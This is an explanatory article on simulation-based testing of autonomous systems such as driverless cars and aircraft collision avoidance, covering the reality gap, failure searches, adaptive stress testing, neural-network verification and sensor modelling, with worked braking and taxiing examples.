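# Simulation-based checking of autonomous systems and the limits set by inaccurate models

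## What a simulated test is and what it assumes

Simulation-based testing means running an autonomous system in a computer model of the world to judge whether it would behave safely in the real one. An autonomous system is a machine or program that acts without a person directing each step, such as a driverless car, drone, spacecraft, warehouse robot or software agent that carries out tasks on a computer. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the European Commission's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, defines simulation as "the imitation of the operation of a real-world process or system over time" and virtual testing as testing a system with one or more simulation models.

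The system under test is the software, with or without its hardware, whose behaviour the testers want to judge. A scenario describes the place, the conditions, the other actors and what they do over time. Each run of a scenario returns a verdict of pass or fail. Testers draw scenarios from the system's operational domain, meaning the places, conditions and uses its makers designed it for.

### Why engineers test in simulation

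Dangerous situations are so rare that human drivers go tens of thousands of miles between serious crashes, as Understanding Robots points out in *Tesla is finally scaling up driverless robotaxi service*. A passenger who rides in a driverless car for many hours without incident has therefore learned little about its safety. Waymo, the American robotaxi company, reports more than 270 million driverless miles through July 2026, which should be enough for a statistical comparison with human drivers. A new company has no such record and can only get one by putting its cars on public roads before it has the evidence that should justify doing so.

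Engineers can produce rare cases on demand in a simulator. Waymo presented one such simulator, its World Model, in February 2026. According to Clubic's *Incroyable mais... presque vrai*, Waymo's engineers use it to confront the car with a lorry driving the wrong way, a flooded street or an elephant crossing an avenue, sometimes repeating a scene hundreds of times.

Real tests also put people at risk, because the failures a road test is meant to find happen among road users who never agreed to take part. The EU's track tests replace the pedestrian with a dummy that crosses the lane at 5 km/h, so even a physical test can include a stand-in for part of the world.

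The car's software also keeps changing. An update can alter how the car behaves, so evidence about the old version may not carry over to the new one. Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues (2026) note in *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* that proving a human-level fatality rate on the road would take hundreds of millions of kilometres. No developer can repeat that for each release. A simulator can rerun the same scenarios in parallel and at lower cost.

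Regulators accept simulated evidence, with limits. The EU rules of 2022 let manufacturers combine simulation, track tests and road tests, but do not allow approval to rest on simulation alone. In June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. According to *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026), these call for the same three kinds of evidence and require virtual testing tools to meet strict credibility criteria. Credibility here means the documented grounds for trusting a simulation for one stated use.

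### Why reading the code does not settle the matter

Many autonomous systems contain learned components, whose behaviour comes from training on data and not from written rules. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) distinguishes two designs. In a modular system, a perception module finds objects in the sensor data, typically with a neural network, a planning module chooses a path around them, and a control module turns the path into steering and braking. In an end-to-end system, neural networks map camera images directly to steering, throttle and brake.

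An inspector can read a written rule such as "brake if an obstacle lies within the stopping distance" and work out when it will apply. An inspector cannot do this with a neural network, because no line of its code states what counts as a pedestrian. The code is a fairly short program that multiplies and adds, using a very large set of numbers fixed by training. Whether the network recognises a person in a dark coat at dusk depends on the image and on all those numbers together.

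Methods that use knowledge of a system's inner design can give high confidence, and researchers have improved them for small networks. However, they did not scale to the large networks used in practice, according to Stanford AI Lab's *black box safety validation*. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020) described the usual alternative in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*. Complexity often rules out formal verification (a mathematical proof that the system meets its specification), and real tests can be too dangerous during development. Testers therefore place the system in a simulated environment and treat it as a black box, judging it only by what it does.

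### Open-loop and closed-loop tests

The easiest way to test a learned component is an open-loop test, in which the system receives only recorded or fixed inputs and its outputs do not affect anything that comes later. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), the UN rules for driver assistance, likewise defines such a test by the absence of feedback between the system and the environment.

Suppose the recording comes from a car that drove down a street with a pedestrian in it. If the system under test tells the car to brake, the next image still shows what the original car recorded as it continued at its original speed. Testers can check whether and when the system gave the command, but not whether the car would have stopped in time. For that they need a closed-loop test, in which the system's actions change what it senses next. When the simulated car brakes, the street approaches more slowly.

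Open-loop tests miss accumulating errors, interaction with other road users and the ability to recover from a mistake, according to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026). As errors accumulate, a system that steers slightly wide will soon view the road from a position that the recorded human driver never occupied, and the recording has no images from there. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) adds that open-loop scores often penalise valid alternatives to the human driver's choice, such as passing an obstacle on the other side.

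Open-loop and closed-loop tests still agree more often than these objections might suggest. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (2026) compares published scores on NAVSIM, an open-loop benchmark, and Bench2Drive, a closed-loop one. For the eight driving methods with complete scores on both, the overall rank correlation was 0.90, where 1 would mean an identical order, though some methods clearly swapped places. The correlation for NAVSIM's collision sub-score was much lower, at 0.45. Methods that traded progress for safety ranked high on NAVSIM but lost points on Bench2Drive for timeouts and slow driving. The sample is small, and because Bench2Drive also runs in a simulator, these figures don't measure how well either test predicts real driving.

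Closing the loop makes the result depend on more models, including one of how the car moves and one of how the other actors respond. *DriveE2E* (2025) partly closes the loop. The simulator generates the car's view, while the other actors repeat trajectories recorded in real traffic. Their movements are realistic, but they do not react to the car. For example, a replayed cyclist will ride into the car if it stops on the cyclist's recorded path.

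### Which parts are real

Engineers name closed-loop tests by how much of the real machine they include. In a model-in-the-loop test, even the driving logic is a computational model. A software-in-the-loop test runs the real software on general-purpose computers and simulates everything else. A hardware-in-the-loop test runs that software on the real controller hardware, whose inputs and outputs are connected to the simulation. A vehicle-in-the-loop test puts a real vehicle on a track or test bed and simulates some or all of its surroundings. In a mixed-reality test, the vehicle drives with its real sensors while a computer adds virtual objects to their signals.

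These names do not fix which parts are real, as Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues warn. For their mapping of the research they separate six parts, each of which may be real or simulated:

- scenario, in the narrower sense of the road and the environmental conditions;
- actors, meaning other vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists, and their behaviour;
- perception, meaning the sensors and the observations they deliver;
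- localization, the estimate of the vehicle's own position and state;
- actuation, which covers steering, brakes, throttle and the way the vehicle moves;
- computer and control, meaning the driving software and the computer that runs it.

A part of a test that is built from real data, such as a street reconstructed from camera footage, is still simulated.

Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco built four test set-ups around one small model car in an indoor laboratory. In the vehicle-in-the-loop and mixed-reality tests, the driving system receives sensor data and sends commands to the physical car. Motion-capture cameras track the car, and the simulator uses its position to draw the next view. For mixed reality, the software lays virtual objects over the live camera image. For each pixel in the depth data, the software keeps whichever surface is nearer, real or virtual, so that a virtual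 box can hide a real wall.

| Part | Software-in-the-loop | Vehicle-in-the-loop | Mixed reality | Real run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario (track and room) | Simulated | Simulated | Real | Real |
| Actors (obstacles) | Simulated | Simulated | Virtual, inserted | Real |
| Perception | Simulated sensors | Simulated sensors | Real sensors plus inserted objects | Real sensors |
| Localization (modular system) | From the simulator | Motion capture | Motion capture | Motion capture |
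| Actuation | Simulated | Real car | Real car | Real car |
| Computer | Workstation | Workstation | Workstation | Workstation |

Even in the real run, shown in the last column, the driving software ran on a workstation instead of on board the car, and external cameras supplied the position. The researchers had a good reason for this, since they wanted the same computer and comparable delays in all four set-ups. But a delay that arises only on a car's own computer would not show up in any of the four columns.

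The list of six omits the person who supervises the system, assists it or takes over from it. Some systems have no such person, but driver assistance under UN Regulation No 171 depends on one because the driver stays responsible throughout. Testers can put a real person in a driving simulator (driver-in-the-loop) or assume how that person will behave.

### What a pass means

Every simulated part is a model, and the models fall into three groups. The environment model covers the surroundings, the sensor signals and the other actors. The operator model describes how the supervising person is assumed to behave. The platform model covers the computer, including its timing and arithmetic, and the machine's actuators and body. Localization belongs to more than one group because it depends on both sensors and software.

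A simulated pass therefore means that the system is safe in this scenario if the models are accurate enough. Models leave things out by design, and the European Commission's definition of abstraction includes the assumption that whatever the modeller ignores will not significantly affect the intended use. For a single pass or fail verdict, no difference between model and reality can be large enough to change the verdict.

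Engineers call the difference between a simulated run and the corresponding real run the reality gap. Some of it is visible, such as a wrongly drawn road marking or a crude figure of a pedestrian, but visible flaws may not change the test result, while a small timing error may reverse it.

The gap between simulation and reality can make a test result wrong in two ways. False confidence is a simulated pass where the real system fails, which happens when the simulated conditions are easier than the real ones. A false alarm is a simulated failure that does not occur in reality, and it leads engineers to look for a defect in the system when the defect is in the simulator. False confidence is the more dangerous error. It is also harder to notice, because engineers have no particular reason to re-examine a pass, whereas a failure gives them a specific scenario to examine, which they can often rerun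 on a track with a dummy. A paired test, which runs the same scenario once in simulation and once in reality, can expose false confidence before an accident does, but only for the scenarios that someone chose to pair.

A total of simulated miles leaves out the test conditions. In 肖's interview *对话图灵奖得主希发基思* (2026), Joseph Sifakis, a Turing Award winner who advises the Chinese ride-hailing company Caocao, objected to one American firm's claim of 10 to 11 billion accident-free simulated miles. He argued that such a number is meaningless unless the firm ties it to real driving and states the weather, road conditions and vehicle configuration. UN Regulation No 171 similarly recommends that manufacturers justify their modelling assumptions and list the sources of uncertainty. A June 2026 proposal, which GlobalAutoRegs lists under *ADS* (2026), would have manufacturers document the scope and limitations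 of each simulation toolchain.

### A braking example

For example, a car is travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) when its sensors detect a pedestrian 25 m ahead. The system takes 0.2 s to react and then brakes at 7 m/s².

During the reaction time the car covers 15 × 0.2 = 3.0 m at full speed. Braking from 15 m/s to a standstill at 7 m/s² takes about 2.1 s, at an average speed of 7.5 m/s, and the distance is 15²/(2 × 7) = 16.1 m. Altogether:

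15 × 0.2 + 15²/(2 × 7) = 19.1 m

The car stops 5.9 m short of the pedestrian, and the simulated test returns a pass. This only just counts as an emergency stop. The car needs to brake at 15²/(2 × 22) = 5.1 m/s² or more to halt within the 22 m left after the reaction time. Under UN Regulation No 171, there is a risk of imminent collision when braking below 5 m/s² cannot prevent the crash.

The arithmetic is beyond dispute. Its inputs, however, rest on assumptions, most of which do not appear in the formula:

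- The sensors deliver a usable signal at 25 m, in whatever light and weather the real street has.
- The detector, a learned component, recognises a real pedestrian as early as it recognises the simulated one.
- The pedestrian stays 25 m from where the car began to react, and does not walk towards it.
- No other road user matters. Nobody is following too closely, and nothing forces the car to swerve.
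- The system has its own speed and its distance to the pedestrian right.
- The full chain from sensor signal to braking takes 0.2 s on the car's own computer, every time, including when that computer is busy.
- The brakes reach 7 m/s² at once and hold it until the car stands still.
- The tyres grip well enough. On a level road, 7 m/s² takes a friction coefficient of about 0.7.
- Any person supervising the car leaves the controls alone, or at least does nothing that lengthens the stop.
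- "Pass" means stopping short of the pedestrian, by any margin, and the test has no other way to fail.

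## Choosing a check for a learned component: searching for failures or proving their absence

In the braking example, the car passed for one combination of distance, reaction time and deceleration. Whoever approves the car also needs to know about other combinations. Engineers can search the possible scenarios for one in which the car fails, or they can try to prove that no such scenario exists.

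Searching for failures requires a simulator that engineers can run many times, while proving their absence requires a mathematical description of the system and everything it interacts with. Corso and colleagues explain that proof methods are hard to apply to large systems because a proof covers every possible execution, and that a search works on almost any system but rarely shows that failures are absent.

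### Writing the requirement as a number

A pass-or-fail verdict gives a search little guidance because it doesn't show how close a passing run came to failing. Testers therefore score each run with a number, called its robustness, that is positive when the system meets the safety requirement and negative when the system violates it. For the braking car, this number can be the distance left between the car and the pedestrian, which was 5.9 m.

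Testers often write requirements about several quantities over time in signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements about measured signals that use terms such as "always" or "within 100 seconds". One example in the survey is a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Either separation is enough for safety, so the robustness at each moment is the larger of the horizontal distance minus 500 and the vertical distance minus 100. The robustness of the whole flight is the lowest of these values. If two aircraft are 300 feet apart horizontally and 140 feet apart vertically at their worst moment, the flight scores 40.

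The score can mislead a search. Horizontal distances between aircraft are usually much larger than vertical ones, so they can dominate the score. Testers can rescale both if they know in advance what range each will take. A search also finds only violations of the written requirement. A car that avoids a pedestrian by swerving into oncoming traffic scores well if the requirement mentions only the pedestrian.

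### A small search by hand

Suppose the testers let two things vary in the braking scenario. The delay before braking can be 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6 s, depending on how busy the car's computer is. The road surface limits the deceleration to 7, 6 or 5 m/s². The speed stays at 15 m/s and the pedestrian at 25 m. With delay t and deceleration a, the robustness in metres is:

ρ = 25 − 15t − 15²/(2a)

A negative value is the extra distance the car would have needed.

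| Delay | 7 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 5 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 5.93 | 3.25 | −0.50 |
| 0.4 s | 2.93 | 0.25 | −3.50 |
| 0.6 s | −0.07 | −2.75 | −6.50 |

The optimiser does not have this table and must run the simulator to get each entry. It starts with the normal case, at 5.93, and changes one parameter at a time. A longer delay gives 2.93 and a more slippery road gives 3.25, so it keeps the longer delay. From there, a deceleration of 6 m/s² gives 0.25 and a delay of 0.6 s gives −0.07, which means the car hit the pedestrian. The search took five runs out of a possible nine. That saves only four runs, but a scenario with ten parameters of ten values each has ten billion combinations.

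A search for any failure, which researchers call falsification, would stop at this point. If the testers let the optimiser continue, it would reach the lowest value, −6.50, where the delay is longest and the road most slippery. This may not be the failure that matters most. Suppose the testers expect the three delays with probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1%, and the three decelerations with 80%, 15% and 5%, independently of each other. The worst case then has a probability of 0.01 × 0.05, or 0.05%. An ordinary delay on the most slippery road has a probability of 0.90 × 0.05, or 4.5%, which makes it by far the most likely failure, although the car overshoots by only half a metre. Adding up the probabilities of all the failing entries would give a failure rate, which is a separate task with its own methods.

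Real searches differ mainly in scale. The tester usually varies a sequence of events, such as what every other driver does each second, and the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with their length. The survey describes ways of searching these sequences with optimisers, methods from robot path planning, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which choices earn the highest reward. Three of its authors also wrote a textbook on the subject with Sydney Katz, *Algorithms for Validation* (2026).

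### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing searches for the most likely failure. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018), in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, include likelihood in the score because a search can almost always find some failure, for example by making an oncoming car swerve across the road at the last moment. No system could avoid that collision, so finding it teaches engineers little.

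Lee and colleagues applied the method to prototypes of ACAS X, a collision avoidance system for aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was developing it to replace TCAS, the system then in use. Both systems monitor nearby aircraft and instruct the pilot to climb, descend or hold, typically 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision. The FAA supplied the prototypes as compiled programs that did not reveal their internal state, so the researchers had to treat them as black boxes, as they would a large neural network.

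In the simulator, two aircraft approach each other for up to 50 steps of one second. Unless an instruction is in force, the pilots manoeuvre at random, following a statistical model built from radar data on US airspace. The search controls this randomness by choosing a seed for each step, a starting number that determines the simulator's random numbers and therefore what happens in that step. *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020) recommends seeds for this application because the simulator combines sensor, aircraft and pilot models that would be complicated to control one by one.

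The search earns a reward for each run, made up of three parts:

- a bonus if the run ends in a near mid-air collision;
- a penalty equal to the miss distance if it does not;
- at each step, the logarithm of the probability of what happened.

Adding the logarithms of probabilities is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, so the total is higher for failures made up of likely events. A tree search then maximises this total, devoting more runs to the opening moves that have scored well so far.

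The search found near mid-air collisions in 18 of 100 two-aircraft encounters. In a separate comparison, plain random sampling with the same computing time found none. The researchers started from positions likely to lead to trouble and steered each run towards it, so the 18% is not a failure rate. In several of the 18, the aircraft crossed in altitude while a pilot was still reacting to an instruction, so the other aircraft was already above by the time the pilot began to climb.

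With three aircraft, the search succeeded in 25 of 100 encounters. Some of these revealed a design weakness. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases all three received conflicting messages. The system then told all of them to follow the same climb rate, so they closed in on each other without gaining vertical separation. The developers already knew of the problem and were working on it.

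Lee and colleagues also ran two simulators, one with ACAS X and one with TCAS, and searched for encounters in which only one system failed. Of 27,000 flight paths that the search returned, 28 ended in a near collision with ACAS X but not with TCAS. The reverse search, also with 27,000 paths, found 39. Engineers can use the same method to compare a software update with the previous version. Because both versions run in the same simulated world, the results exclude any failure that a simulator fault causes in both.

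### When the search finds a fault in the simulator

An optimiser lowers the score in any way the simulator allows, including by exploiting the simulator's errors. Suppose a programming error leaves a thin frictionless strip where two tiles of a simulated road meet. Random tests will rarely have the car braking on that strip at the wrong moment. A search that can shift the pedestrian by a few centimetres at a time will find lower scores there, concentrate on the strip, and return a collision that is a false alarm.

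Omissions from a simulator can have the same effect as bugs. In some of the ACAS X encounters, one aircraft suddenly accelerated vertically towards another just as they were about to pass. Real pilots receive a traffic alert well before the first instruction to manoeuvre, which makes such blunders less likely. The simulator did not include the effect of these alerts, so Lee and colleagues judged the encounters to be even rarer than their model predicted. In another encounter, the aircraft started in positions they may have had no realistic way of reaching.

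The assumptions about pilots also led to doubtful failures. The simulated pilots kept flying as they had intended for exactly five seconds after the first instruction, then obeyed it perfectly. During those five seconds, the search made them manoeuvre hard in the wrong direction, which real pilots do not normally do.

Engineers therefore have to examine each failure before they change the system. They can replay the run and check whether every event is physically possible. They can also alter the models slightly to see if the failure persists. The first failure in the braking example disappears if the brakes deliver 7.1 m/s² instead of 7, because the 7 cm overshoot becomes a pass with 15 cm to spare. Testers can also build some realism into the score. One search in the survey by Corso and colleagues penalises events that break set constraints, which helps to keep the other simulated drivers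 within traffic law.

None of this helps against errors in the other direction. If the simulated brakes grip better than the real ones, the scores come out too high and the search turns to other scenarios. Running the search longer does not expose the error. Even within the simulator, a search that finds no failure may have missed one. When Lee and colleagues' search found no near collision, they could not tell whether none was possible or the search had missed it.

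### Proving a bound on a network's output

A proof can remove that last ambiguity. The basic question is whether any input in a given range can make the network produce an output in a forbidden range. A continuous range contains infinitely many inputs, so the analysis calculates with whole ranges instead of testing inputs one by one.

For example, a network might have one input x, between 1 and 2, and two hidden units. One unit computes x − 1 and the other 2 − x. Each replaces a negative result with zero, an operation called ReLU that many real networks use. The output y is their sum, and the requirement is that y never exceeds 1.5.

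Over the full range, each unit lies between 0 and 1, so the calculation bounds their sum between 0 and 2, and the proof fails. The true output is always (x − 1) + (2 − x) = 1. The bound is loose because it treats each unit separately, although one falls as the other rises. Splitting the range in half tightens it. For x between 1 and 1.5, the first unit is at most 0.5 and the second at most 1, so y is at most 1.5. The other half gives the same bound, which completes the proof.

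Larger networks need many more splits. Each ReLU unit can be on or off, so n units allow up to 2ⁿ combinations. Reluplex, a proof program from 2017, reduced the work by splitting cases only where the proof required it. Its developers tested it on the networks of ACAS Xu, the version of ACAS X for unmanned aircraft. These networks were favourable cases because they were small and had only a few inputs, such as distance and speed. Any such proof assumes that the deployed computer does the same arithmetic as the analysis, but rounding can make their results differ.

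### Following the loop of network and physics

A bound on the output does not establish safety by itself, because a steering command of 3° may be harmless in the middle of a runway but dangerous at its edge. The proof also has to cover the vehicle's movement over time, using what researchers call reachability analysis.

Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, did this for a light aircraft taxiing down a runway at 5 m/s. Two numbers describe its state: the distance p from the centre line and the angle θ between its heading and that line. The analysis works as follows:

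1. Divide all positions and headings into small cells.
2. For each cell, bound the steering commands that the network can give.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell the aircraft could occupy one step later.
4. Repeat, and check whether any chain of cells leads off the runway.

In one example cell, the aircraft's distance p from the centre line is 2.0 to 2.2 m and its heading θ is 2.0° to 2.5° away from the line. In a one-second step, it moves sideways by 5 × sin θ metres, so it ends up between 2.17 and 2.42 m from the line. The controller sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ, with p in metres and the angles in degrees. If the network measures p and θ exactly, the steering angle is between −2.7° and −2.4°. The front and rear wheels are 5 m apart, so at this speed the heading changes by about the steering angle each second, and the new heading is between −0.7° and 0.1°.

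Now suppose the network's estimates can be wrong by up to 0.5 m and 1°. The new heading could be anywhere from −1.5° to 1.0°, a range nearly three times as wide. The aircraft could therefore be in more cells, and the analysis has to follow all of them.

The analysis rounds outward, counting every cell the aircraft might touch. If no chain of cells leads off the runway, the modelled aircraft cannot leave it. If one does, the result is inconclusive, because the rounding alone may have created that path. Any failure found by a search really happens in the simulator, but a search that finds none is inconclusive.

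### The difficulty with cameras

The perception error in that calculation was assumed. When a network steers by camera images, the error has to be derived, and no formula relates the physical scene to the pixels in the image. The same position on the runway produces different images at noon, at dusk and after rain. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) states that no established method describes mathematically the range of images a system might encounter in the real world.

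Dividing the images into cells, as with position and heading, is impractical. The taxiing controller's input is only 8 × 16 grey pixels, but using 128 bins for each pixel would produce a 270-digit number of cells. Most of them would contain noise, and nobody can specify which ones look like a runway. Much of the earlier work avoided the problem by proving that small amounts of noise in an image cannot change the output too much. Katz and colleagues object that this leaves out changes such as different lighting or skid marks.

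Researchers therefore replace the camera with a simpler model that a proof can handle. One substitute is a second neural network that generates images. Another is a table of error probabilities, which replaces both the camera and the perception network.

### Replacing the camera with an image generator

Katz and colleagues trained an image generator on 10,000 flight simulator images, all from one 200-metre stretch of runway. They trained it against a second network, which was trained to distinguish generated images from the originals. The generator takes the aircraft's position and heading, plus two numbers that represent other variation, such as whether a dash of the centre line is in view. It returns an image of 8 × 16 pixels.

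They then joined the generator to the controller. The combined network takes four numbers and returns the position estimates that determine the steering, so the methods for small inputs apply. Using 16,384 cells, they proved that the aircraft stays on the runway from any starting position on it if its initial heading error is reasonably small. They also proved that an aircraft starting with a heading within 10° of the centre line reaches the area near the line within 16 seconds and stays there.

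Katz and colleagues acknowledge that these guarantees hold only for images that the generator can produce. They needed a simpler generator than the original for the proof tools, so they trained two candidates. One produced only views between the dashes of the centre line, so a proof using it could have been correct but would have covered only a runway without dashes. They chose the other, which often produced visibly flawed images at the limits of its two extra inputs, and excluded those extreme values from the proof.

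To measure what the generator misses, Katz and colleagues calculated the distance from each training image to the closest image the generator can make. Even the worst match showed only a slight shift in the angle of the runway's edge line. This is good evidence that the generator covers the training images, but those images came from a simulator and may not cover the real runway. The proof therefore depends on the simulator's graphics as much as an ordinary simulated test would. They left other weather and times of day to future work.

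*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (2024) applies the approach to larger networks, including one that takes 32 × 32 pixel colour images, for a taxiing system and a braking system. Its analysis is tighter because it follows more than one control step at a time, so less error builds up from rounding outward. In one taxiing case with coarse cells, only the two-step version could prove safety at 3 seconds. Tighter analysis makes more proofs succeed, but it does not make the generated images more realistic.

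### Replacing perception with a table of errors

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, analysed TaxiNet, a perception network in an experimental taxiing system that Boeing was developing. It takes colour images of 360 × 200 pixels, about 70 times as many pixels as a 32 × 32 image. They did not put the network into the proof at all. They ran it on 11,108 images with known positions and counted its mistakes. For the heading, in three coarse classes, the counts give these probabilities:

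| True heading | Estimated straight | Estimated left | Estimated right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

A similar table covers the distance from the centre line. A program called a probabilistic model checker then combines both tables with simple models of the controller and the aircraft, and calculates the probability that the aircraft ever leaves the taxiway or turns too far. The size of the network does not affect this calculation. One query over 30 steps took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop.

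The first two steps can be followed by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line, pointing straight ahead. Mostly because the network mistakes "straight" for "left", the controller steers right with a probability of 26.6%. The aircraft is now to the right of the line and heading right. In this coarse model, a second right turn takes it past the permitted 35°. For that, the network must nearly always make two mistakes at once, placing the aircraft on the centre line (33.9%) and estimating its heading as left (10.7%). The combined probability is:

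0.266 × 0.339 × 0.107 ≈ 0.0096

This amounts to roughly a 1% chance of a violation after two decisions, provided the table is accurate. If the network confused right with left three times as often in poor light, the true probability would be close to 3%, even though the calculation would still be correct for the table it used.

Păsăreanu and colleagues state the main assumptions, which are that the images are representative and that conditions do not drift away from them. They also treat mistakes about position and heading as independent, which the multiplication above requires. Some of the model's zero probabilities are also doubtful. The network never mistook left for right in 2,101 images, so the model sets the probability of that mistake to zero, but a true rate of one in a thousand could easily produce the same result.

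The table also treats successive images as independent, although glare or a skid mark may affect many images in a row. This matters for an added safeguard, which checks the network's internal values and rejects suspect images. It accepts 82.1% of the images, and on these the accuracy for heading rises from 70% to 76%. After a rejection the system reads the camera again, and it aborts after ten rejections in a row. In the model, the probability of ten straight rejections is 0.179¹⁰, or about 3 in 100 million. On a real taxiway it would probably be higher, because whatever spoiled one image would often still be there for the next.

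*Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) corrects part of this error. It divides the TaxiNet images into bright and dark and builds a separate table for each. A dark taxiway then stays dark for the whole run, whereas with a single pooled table the lighting can in effect change at every step. The approach still requires somebody to know that lighting matters and to have enough images of each kind.

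### The argument about modelling the environment

A proof applies only to the environment it specifies. *Trustworthy AI* (2020) writes what must be proved as E, M ⊨ P, meaning that the system M has the property P in the environment E.

Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016), in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence*, argue that the environment model, E, is harder to supply for AI systems than for the hardware and software that engineers have verified in the past. A device driver, for instance, has a well-defined interface to the rest of the computer, so engineers can let the modelled environment do anything the interface permits, including things that will never happen. The extra behaviour makes the proof harder, but the result still holds for the real environment.

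This approach fails for a car in rush-hour traffic, where it may be impossible even to list the relevant variables. If the model lets pedestrians leap in any direction at any moment, the proof program will report many collisions that could never occur. If the modellers restrict pedestrians to behaviour learned from data, the proof depends on the quality of that data and can give false confidence.

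Seshia and colleagues propose that engineers work backwards from the requirement to find assumptions about the environment that are sufficient for safety and that the system can check while it operates. They also advise stating requirements for the whole system. It is very hard to define formally what a pedestrian looks like, but easy to require a minimum distance from every object.

The proposal usefully turns hidden assumptions into a list that others can inspect. It would suit the separate tables for bright and dark taxiways, since the system could use a light sensor to choose between them. But if a car detects only while braking that the road is more slippery than assumed, it may have no safe option left, and a condition that nobody thought of can't be monitored. Seshia and colleagues acknowledged that finding assumptions a system can monitor had so far worked only in simple cases.

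### Matching the check to the system

The closed-loop proofs described here cover small systems. Proofs that include both the image generator and the controller handle images of up to 32 × 32 pixels. Proofs that use a table of errors do not depend on the size of the network, and the 2025 work applies them to TaxiNet and a simulated F1Tenth car, a model racing car on a track. A few numbers describe the state of either vehicle. A road car needs several more for each cyclist and pedestrian around it, and the number of cells grows exponentially as these are added.

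Testers of a complete driving system will therefore mostly have to rely on search. A proof is worth attempting for a part with few inputs, such as a controller that receives distances and speeds. The two methods also work well together. In the taxiing example, engineers could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway as long as the perception error remains below 0.5 m and 1°, then search the simulator for images that push the error above those limits. Each such image shows a situation that the proof does not cover, and engineers can recreate it on a real runway to see whether the real camera causes the same error.

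## Modelling the surroundings and the sensors

Searches and proofs both depend on the values that modellers give the surroundings, such as the deceleration that the road allows in the braking example. Suppose the simulator assumes a dry road and 7 m/s², while the real road is wet and allows only 4 m/s². The stopping distance becomes:

15 × 0.2 + 15²/(2 × 4) = 31.1 m

The car has only 22 m left to brake after the reaction time, so it hits the pedestrian at √(15² − 2 × 4 × 22) = 7 m/s, or 25 km/h. In the simulator, it had passed the test by stopping 5.9 m short of the pedestrian.

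### Friction and other physical parameters

An error in friction changes the test result only if the assumed and actual decelerations fall on opposite sides of the 5.1 m/s² that the car needs in this scenario. A simulator that assumes 7 m/s² on a road that allows 6 still gives the right result. One that assumes 5.4 on a road that allows 4.9 gives a false pass, although its error is only half as large. Leaving out a 5% downhill gradient would cause an error of that size, because gravity reduces the available deceleration by about 0.5 m/s². Engineers can find the critical value by rerunning the scenario with different decelerations, and then measure most carefully near it.

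A single friction value describes a wet road poorly. Grip depends on the surface, the tread and the depth of the water, and it falls with speed because the tyre has less time to push the water aside. Suppose a track test from 15 m/s gives a deceleration of 4 m/s², and engineers use that figure to simulate braking from 25 m/s. The simulated braking distance is 25²/(2 × 4) = 78 m. If the real car averages only 3 m/s² from the higher speed, it needs 104 m.

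If a simulator models road grip inaccurately, the simulated car and the real one can slow down at different rates under the same brake command. Engineers check for this error by braking the real car on a wetted track from several speeds and at several water depths, then comparing the recorded speeds with the simulated ones. Logs from ordinary driving cover many more surfaces but provide less information about each, because a car that brakes gently at 3 m/s² without slipping shows only that the road allows braking of at least 3 m/s².

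### How simulators compute sensor signals

For a camera, the simulator works out which surface appears at each pixel and how much light from the sun, the sky and any lamps that surface reflects towards the lens. Light that has bounced off several surfaces takes the most computing to simulate, so real-time simulators approximate it. A second model then adds the effects of the lens and the image sensor, such as blur, distortion and noise.

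A lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. The simplest lidar model follows a straight line from the sensor to the first surface and gives the exact distance to it. A real lidar registers the surface only if enough light comes back, which depends on the distance, the material and the air in between.

Suppose fog removes 3% of a lidar's light for every metre travelled. About 22% of the light (0.97⁵⁰) then survives the 50 m round trip to a pedestrian 25 m away. The returning light also weakens with the square of the distance, even in clear air. With both effects combined, a dark coat that the lidar can just detect at 50 m in clear air is detectable only within about 24 m in this fog.

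If fog delays the first detection of the pedestrian until 24 m, the car still stops in time on the dry road. On a damp road that limits braking to 5.2 m/s², the car needs 24.6 m to stop, so it hits the pedestrian. The simulator without fog still returns a pass for the damp road because it places the first detection at 25 m. Neither the fog nor the damp road would have caused the collision alone.

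Radar uses radio waves, and also uses the shift in their frequency to measure how fast an object is approaching. The echo from a small object weakens with the fourth power of the distance, so doubling the distance leaves a sixteenth of the signal. The echo also depends on the object's shape and angle, since a flat metal panel can reflect most of the wave away from the sensor.

Radar waves can also reach objects by indirect routes, an effect called multipath. Suppose a car is 20 m ahead and a metal barrier runs 3 m to one side. A wave that bounces off the barrier on the way out and on the way back makes the radar detect a ghost car about 20.9 m away, on the far side of the barrier. A simulator that models only direct paths won't reproduce this ghost, so it cannot show whether the system under test would brake for it.

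Simple sensor models usually leave out multipath and several other effects:

| Effect | What happens to the real signal | A test that reveals the omission |
|---|---|---|
| Multipath | Indirect echoes create ghost objects or weaken the direct echo | Place a target beside a metal barrier and look for echoes where nothing stands |
| Glare | Low sun or headlights wash out part of the camera image | Drive the same street towards the low sun and away from it |
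| Spray | Water behind a lorry reflects laser pulses and hides the traffic ahead | Follow a lorry along a wetted track at set speeds |
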